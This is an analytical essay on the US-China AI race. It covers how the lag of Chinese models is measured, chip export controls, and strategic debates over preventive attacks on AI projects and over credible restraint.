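Since 2016, the United States and China have each been alarmed by signs that the other was ahead in AI or soon would be. Cold War analysts disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they agreed on what to count. Analysts have no comparable unit for measuring AI, and in 2026 their estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a few weeks to a year.

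### Sputnik moments

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then the best in the world. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan came out only two months after the second match, so the first is more likely to have influenced it.

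*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

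The next shock came on 20 January 2025, when the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the news wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is a good one because R1, like Sputnik, proved less than the alarm suggested. It showed that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones, but not that China had enough chips to run such models on a large scale or to overtake the United States.

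### Two commissions and their predecessors

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In its March 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The first commission resembled the Gaither panel of 1957 in its membership. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Like the aerospace companies with employees on the Gaither panel, these companies sold what the commission wanted the government to buy. The second commission is more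 like Team B. Congress set it up in 2000 to look for risks in the relationship with China, so it is better placed to notice overlooked threats than exaggerated ones.

The AI commissions had much more public evidence than the Gaither panel, including Chinese research papers and products. But the first commission, like the panel, had to judge intentions. It wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", but a plan shows only what a government hopes to achieve. The 2024 commission offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require.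 A secret programme could still exist, but the published evidence suggests the government is mainly interested in using AI throughout the economy.

The AI commissions' deadlines were also looser than the Gaither panel's, which gave Eisenhower about two years. The 2021 commission wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and thought the United States might be overtaken by about 2030, which left time to collect better evidence. The 2024 commission gave no date by which China might have AGI. That made its warning harder to disprove than the Gaither panel's forecast for 1959, which could be compared with the number of Soviet missiles that year. But both AI commissions published their reports, so outsiders could examine their reasoning immediately.

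### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies have cited the AI race with China when seeking contracts and opposing regulation. Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website financed by Andreessen's firm carried a warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards he started an investment fund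 that buys shares in those industries.

But people with a stake in a claim can be right, or at least closer than others, as the US Army and Navy were about Soviet missiles in 1960. Commercial interests also conflict. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on the chips they can buy, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Chinese companies benefit from claims that they have caught up. The market value of Z.ai, a Beijing developer, rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Critics can have awkward connections too: Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups it describes as having shaped American policy.

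A claim's source is therefore a reason to check it, but some claims are harder to check than others. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Outsiders cannot inspect the records of who used Anthropic's models, where much of the evidence would be. Claims about how good a model is are easier to test, because outsiders can use the model themselves.

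### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs. Most leading Chinese models are "open-weight", so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed and available only through their developers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

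1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty (δ) equals the model's ability (θ). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In a May evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave 1,260 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 800 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

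Evaluators express the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the same level. The table adds two later studies, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The second study compares open models with closed ones on hacking tasks, and both of the open models it reports on are Chinese.

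| Evaluator | Chinese models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI has an interest in the result, since its tasks include helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. The British institute, which works for a different government, got similar results. The best estimate of the lag for the first half of 2026 is about four to eight months.

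Other analysts have reported much smaller gaps, measured in percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed "almost completely", and Business Today (2026) quotes the report's figure of 2.7 per cent for March. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

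These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. Suppose two models have ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 on a scale like those used in chess. The gap is 2.7 per cent, and people comparing their answers would prefer the stronger model 56 per cent of the time. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the gap would be 8 per cent, although the models would be the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating on CAISI's scale was 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's, which is just as uninformative.

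### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, estimated that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a debated figure, to perhaps three to five. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* spoke of "a matter of weeks".

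A week after the release, the British and American evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the software in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The tests were few and covered only hacking, but they show that a model can be weeks behind in one skill and much further behind in another.

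Reports from the following months conflict. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights for its new GLM-5.3 by two weeks because it judged the model highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of limits on chips and distillation.

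### Computing power, chips, adoption and military use

The American lead looks much larger in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 (released in July 2025), while Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max (released that September). Both estimates are speculative, but the first is more than thirty times the second. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier by using their computers more efficiently and, according to their American rivals, by distillation. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try, so a lead in computing could matter more later than benchmark scores suggest.

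Chips explain much of that difference. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, while American developers have plenty of them. Outsiders can't count China's chips exactly because some are smuggled in. Private investment is easier to count. Caixin Global (2026), citing the Stanford index, reports that it was $285.9 billion for American AI, and that the United States had produced 50 notable models to China's 30. China led in robots and produced 41 per cent of the most important research papers.

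China may be strongest in adoption. DW describes Chinese companies putting "good enough" models into businesses, government services and consumer devices across the country. Low prices also help them abroad. The British evaluators found that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An earlier evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption but that use of Chinese models was growing fast. A country that leads in adoption may gain more from AI than the country with the best model. Gul adds that the United States has three leading developers, whereas China has dozens that take turns leading, so slowing any one of them would make little difference.

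Military use is the hardest to compare. In a 2026 report, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind. They thought the models were good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that the Chinese armed forces had not yet deployed them widely because the models need too much power and respond too slowly. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which shows increased effort but not whether the systems work in war.

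### Why an AI lead is hard to see

Developers often use their best models internally before they release them. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos model in February 2026 and announced it in April. If American companies hold their models back for two months and Chinese companies for two weeks, a lag of four months measured by release dates is an actual lag of about five and a half. A developer that never released its best model would distort the comparison much more.

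Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once all score near 100 per cent. CAISI's results for two models show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repairs, public test | 81% | 74% |
| Translating software, private test | 78% | 44% |
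| Abstract puzzles, semi-private test | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

China trails by the most on harder tests and on private ones, whose tasks developers cannot have included in their training data, even by accident. Judging by the first three rows alone, China had nearly caught up. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind.

A developer can learn a good deal from a rival's AI model by querying it, which has no equivalent for Cold War missiles. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown ability from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If much of China's progress comes from American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, and the lag would be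 a poor guide to what China could do alone.

Finally, a government or company can pretend to be ahead. Engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that rivals might spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. Khrushchev's missile claims had much the same effect. Open-weight models are a partial safeguard, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own computers. Such a test shows that the developer can do at least that well, but the developer may have a better model it hasn't released.

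American satellites disproved the missile gap because launch sites were large, slow to build and impossible to move. Analysts can also find data centres from above, since they are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment, and can estimate how much computing they hold. This is closer to measuring the floor space of Soviet missile factories than to counting missiles, because it shows how much a country could train or run but not what it has trained. Satellite images also cannot show how good the models are, just as they could not show how accurate Soviet warheads were.

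### The same lag can mean a larger gap

A lag in months is also misleading when progress changes speed. If Borland always reaches Arden's level of AI seven months late, it falls further behind in capability as progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that its index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the rate doubles again.

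| Progress at the frontier | Gap if the lag is 7 months | Gap if the lag is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 3.5 points | 2 points |
| 14 points a year | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 28 points a year | 16.3 points | 9.3 points |

If the lag stays at seven months, the gap in ability more than doubles when progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year. Borland can even fall further behind in ability while its shrinking lag makes it appear to catch up. If the lag shrinks from seven months to four while progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap grows from 8.2 to 9.3 points.

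Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index and China's Qwen3-Max about 145, a gap of nine points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, but Epoch AI still puts the gap at eight points. The gap in scores may therefore have barely narrowed, though the comparison is rough because the first gap is between an American and a Chinese model and the second is between closed and open models.

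### Another missile gap?

In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. It pointed out that the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of chips, the most influential research and the competition for talent. More than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there after graduating. Some of the warnings were badly wrong. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, said China had as good as won the contest in AI, but American models led Epoch AI's index throughout the years that followed.

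The Bulletin's other example is the original Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. The American project then created secrets that the Soviet Union could steal. The scientists could not have known about Hitler's decision, and the Bulletin accepts that they were right to start. But the history is a warning against proposing a similar project for AGI without good evidence that China has one.

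Others think the American lead is real and that losing it would be disastrous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Officials in Joe Biden's administration came to fear that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. On this view, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and the missile gap is the wrong comparison because the United States really is ahead.

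The missile-gap comparison fits claims that China is already ahead or that its government is racing for AGI, but not the claim that the United States has a lead it may lose. That lead is a window of opportunity, and the evidence for it comes from evaluators' tests of existing models rather than from a forecast. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what AI will be able to do later, which these tests cannot show.

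Americans have also underestimated China. Before R1, many saw the gap as a comfortable buffer, but Business Today reports that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. K3's hacking results suggest that he overstated the change, but the gap is clearly narrowing. British evaluators measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". Sacks is a prominent critic of talk about a race with China, so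 she has no obvious reason to exaggerate how close China is.

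## 2025–2026: The debate on preventive action over AI

There is no public evidence that any government has used force to hold back a rival's AI. The United States has used trade restrictions for that purpose since 2022, and strategists now debate whether it or China might go further. Apart from the trade restrictions, which are documented, the debate consists mostly of argument, with a few models and games.

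### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said it wanted to stop China from using such chips for advanced weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

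The chip embargo was preventive denial, since it was aimed at what China might later do with better AI. The United States also tried to restrain Japan with an oil embargo in 1941, which gave Japan's leaders a deadline. A chip embargo puts much less pressure on a country to fight. Chips already in China keep working, Chinese companies can smuggle in more or use data centres abroad, and Chinese factories can learn to make their own. China responded by restricting trade in metals such as gallium and germanium, and later in rare earths.

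The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023. Donald Trump's administration went further in April 2025 by blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to allow such sales case by case.

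The loosening is some evidence that American leaders did not think a lead of a few months would decide the balance of power. If they had, they would hardly have agreed to sell their rival the means to catch up. But Trump kept Nvidia's newest chips out of the deal, so he evidently thought the lead was worth something.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument that states would go beyond trade restrictions comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission that reported in 2021, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that alone had it might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals would therefore have reason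 to stop another state from building it, whichever outcome they expected.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attack. They argue that this deterrence already exists because they think AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

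The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

Mazarr, who works at RAND, and two colleagues had already raised other objections and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They argued that without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of sites that the other's AI depends on. No obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, so neither would know when to act. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also block the attack, which would reward haste.

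Covert sabotage need not reach every site, which weakens the objection about the number of sites. Like any limited attack, though, it would have to delay the project long enough to justify the risk. The lack of a threshold is a more serious problem. In 1981 Israel knew that the Osirak reactor would soon start up, but no comparable event marks the point at which a series of better AI models becomes a superintelligence.

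Analysts also disagree about how much rivals can learn about each other's AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that US projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress, which would help MAIM work. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods can produce superintelligence. So Chinese leaders might have good intelligence about an American project and still not be alarmed by it.

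Advocates of sabotage need to address the risk that states will also attack AI projects that were never bids for dominance. Debs and Monteiro found that a state with a more effective means of attack needs less evidence before using it, so this risk is greater if AI projects are as easy to disrupt as Hendrycks and colleagues think.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Its results follow from assumed preferences, so they cannot show whether either government is planning sabotage.

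Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race could lead to war. Their argument was aimed at Americans who wanted to win the race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. If both assumptions hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, the race itself makes war between great powers more likely, because the losing side has so much to fear. Anyone who doubts that the advantage would be decisive can reject that conclusion, but then has much less reason to race.

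### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, take a calmer view. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they consider:

1. the nature of the expected shift in power;
2. how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
3. what each would cost;
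4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including harsh demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Before attacking, even leaders who fear the worst would have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war. These conditions are close to those Levy set out for preventive war in general.

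Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a broader category than war.

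An attack to preserve a monopoly would exploit a window of opportunity, while an attack to prevent one would respond to a window of vulnerability. The ranking is plausible because a state that alone had AGI might expect to suffer little harm if it attacked, and a state that was falling behind would have to attack without that advantage. The nearest precedent is somewhat reassuring, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly. But American leaders doubted that their few bombs could win a war, and a state with an AGI monopoly might be more confident.

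Simulations are less reassuring. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players play governments and other leading actors in an AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say concern about this has grown over time.

The game shows that people put in this position do consider attacking. It is a poor guide to how often governments would do so, because the players do not live with the consequences of a war. They also accept for the sake of the game that transformative AI is coming, which real leaders may doubt.

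The behaviour of the two governments fits Burdette and Demelash's view better. Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change both sides' views.

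### Would an AI lead undo nuclear deterrence?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on these questions for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained preventive war as a commitment problem, argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence.

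Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, however much larger its enemies' economies are. An economic boom caused by AGI would therefore not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

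To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If it had 1,000 essential and independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. If AI raised each step's chance to 99.99 per cent, the operation would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, but leaders would have no reliable way of knowing that. The rival could also add decoys, hide its weapons better or find other ways to deliver them.

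In terms of Fearon's earlier model, this means war would remain catastrophic for both sides even as the balance of other kinds of power shifted. A first mover's window of opportunity would be much smaller than many people fear, and its rivals would have less reason to attack before the window opened.

But the window would remain. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against nuclear forces as they are now deployed. He expects the threatened state to adapt, but it could be exposed until it did. His argument also concerns a nuclear state's most vital interests. He thinks better targeting could help the first state with AGI seize other territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example.

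Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's *Striking First*, adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government that disagrees with him could still attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He doubts that the US government could do much to moderate expectations, because AI companies have strong incentives to raise them in order to attract investment.

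The Cold War supports Mueller's point about beliefs, but it also suggests that false beliefs need not lead to attacks. Americans who believed in the bomber and missile gaps mostly responded by buying weapons. Mueller notes that deterrence usually works, and sees no clear reason for it to work less well over AI unless leaders come to see the world as much more dangerous. He also thinks China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, learn from its work and then put the technology to better use. In that case, attacking American AI would damage work China hoped to copy.

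### A long wait or a fast race

The essays disagree about when AGI will arrive, and this explains part of their disagreement about the danger.

| Author | Expected arrival of AGI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Fast, unrestrained competition |
| Fearon | Argument does not depend on a date | Weapons of mass destruction and propaganda in the hands of small groups |
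| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Leaders' beliefs about what AGI will do |

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that states are most likely to miscalculate while they cannot tell how far their rivals have got. They then assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten this period of uncertainty, provided rivals could follow it through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps also thinks AGI could help leaders foresee how an opponent would react in a crisis.

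Cold War experience supports only part of this argument. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles did lead Americans to assume the worst. But correcting the missile gap estimates in 1961 made an American first strike look more feasible, so transparency may help less when it exposes a large imbalance in strength. As Kreps acknowledges, a state may also put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own.

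Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sees the danger in how fast AI could transform the strategic situation. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways of communicating in a crisis, but he warns that this change could happen within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might then strike on incomplete evidence. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but by RAND's definitions it would be preventive.

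Some of Brundage's evidence comes from observation. Leading AI companies now describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks, but two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. This evidence shows that competition can make companies less careful, but the link from there to war between states is inferred rather than observed.

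Theory favours Brundage on the shift in power. In Fearon's model, a sudden decline in power can cause a war that the same decline in small steps would not. A fast shift also leaves less time to check alarming intelligence, as the Gaither panel's two-year deadline did in 1957. Kreps's argument for speed works only if rivals can see each other's progress, and fierce competition gives them reasons to hide it. AI has since advanced at a pace closer to Brundage's forecast than to hers, so the long wait she feared looks less likely.

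### Making AI harder to attack

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack, which are making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and giving the rival a reason to prefer peace. Threatening retaliation works best against large, open attacks and is less useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI in return may not be enough either, since a state losing the race might accept damage on both sides.

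*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is RAND's fullest proposal for making an attack fail. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

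The case for Rideout rests on an analogy with the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The analogy works well for resilience. Dispersed bombers and hidden submarines made an attack less attractive without threatening the other side's forces, and spare or widely spread data centres could do the same. Burdette and Demelash also recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that progress does not depend on a few sites. Such measures are useful whether or not anyone is planning an attack. The analogy is weaker for the other half of the strategy, new military capabilities, because a rival may find it hard to tell whether they are purely defensive.

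Resilience is also expensive. Mueller points out that a country must pay for most defences in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most of America's AI infrastructure and may resist measures that make it less efficient. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI would cost so little that a rival might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed.

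A more basic problem is that a rival may be alarmed when the leader's AI becomes impossible to stop. A programme to protect data centres could give the rival a deadline for attacking, much as Lewis Strauss feared in 1958 that fallout shelters would. Advocates of MAIM would see a further drawback, because in their scheme the vulnerability of each side's AI reassures the other. As Mueller puts it, a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability.

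Rideout makes more sense if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. No single advance would then give one country control over the others, and a rival would have little reason to rush. Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits the two countries do not trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

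### Showing restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what could make other countries believe an American promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage, if the United States gained one, to threaten their survival. If China believed this promise, it would have less reason to attack before the United States gained that advantage.

They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. First, penalties that would restrain the United States today might mean little once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, a new president may have different aims, and overwhelming power may change the aims of a leader who was sincere at the start.

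A state can try to prove its intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public promise damages the state's reputation | A dominant state may not care |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would pay too |
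| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its promise | The sum may have to be enormous |

Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained United States and 60 to an aggressive one, which would gain another 50 by dominating its rivals later. If the United States gives up something worth 8 to prove its good intentions, China learns nothing, because either kind of government would do so. China would learn more from a deposit that the United States forfeits only if it breaks its promise. A restrained government would expect to get the deposit back, while an aggressive one would lose more than it gained by dominating its rivals if the deposit were worth more than 50.

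As one form of deposit, the United States could keep many American AI chips in a country it did not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But no government is likely to put up a deposit as valuable as world domination, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take the chips back by force.

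Patell and Guest also consider making domination technically impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without this restriction, and that the restricted systems would not help build an unrestricted successor. Even a system that refused to help with domination might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

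The problem is easier if China is uncertain about the danger. Suppose its leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If China's leaders would attack only at a risk above 10 per cent, the United States could remove the motive by persuading them that the third probability was 30 per cent, which would cut the combined risk to 7.5 per cent. The reassurance might also need to last only until China caught up.

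For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest modest measures, including regular diplomacy, closer oversight of secret weapons programmes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons developed with AI might lead China to think such weapons were close.

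They also propose giving Congress a stronger role in decisions to use force, so that a president who broke the promise would face opposition at home. But the Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that Patell and Guest cite as attempts to revise Congress's war powers became law.

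## 2025–2026: AI lead perceptions and international agreements

Between May and November 2026, Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times. They agreed to talk about the risks of AI but put no limit on how powerful either country's systems could become. American officials said that China was willing to talk because the United States led in AI, and that the United States had to protect that lead.

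### Three summits

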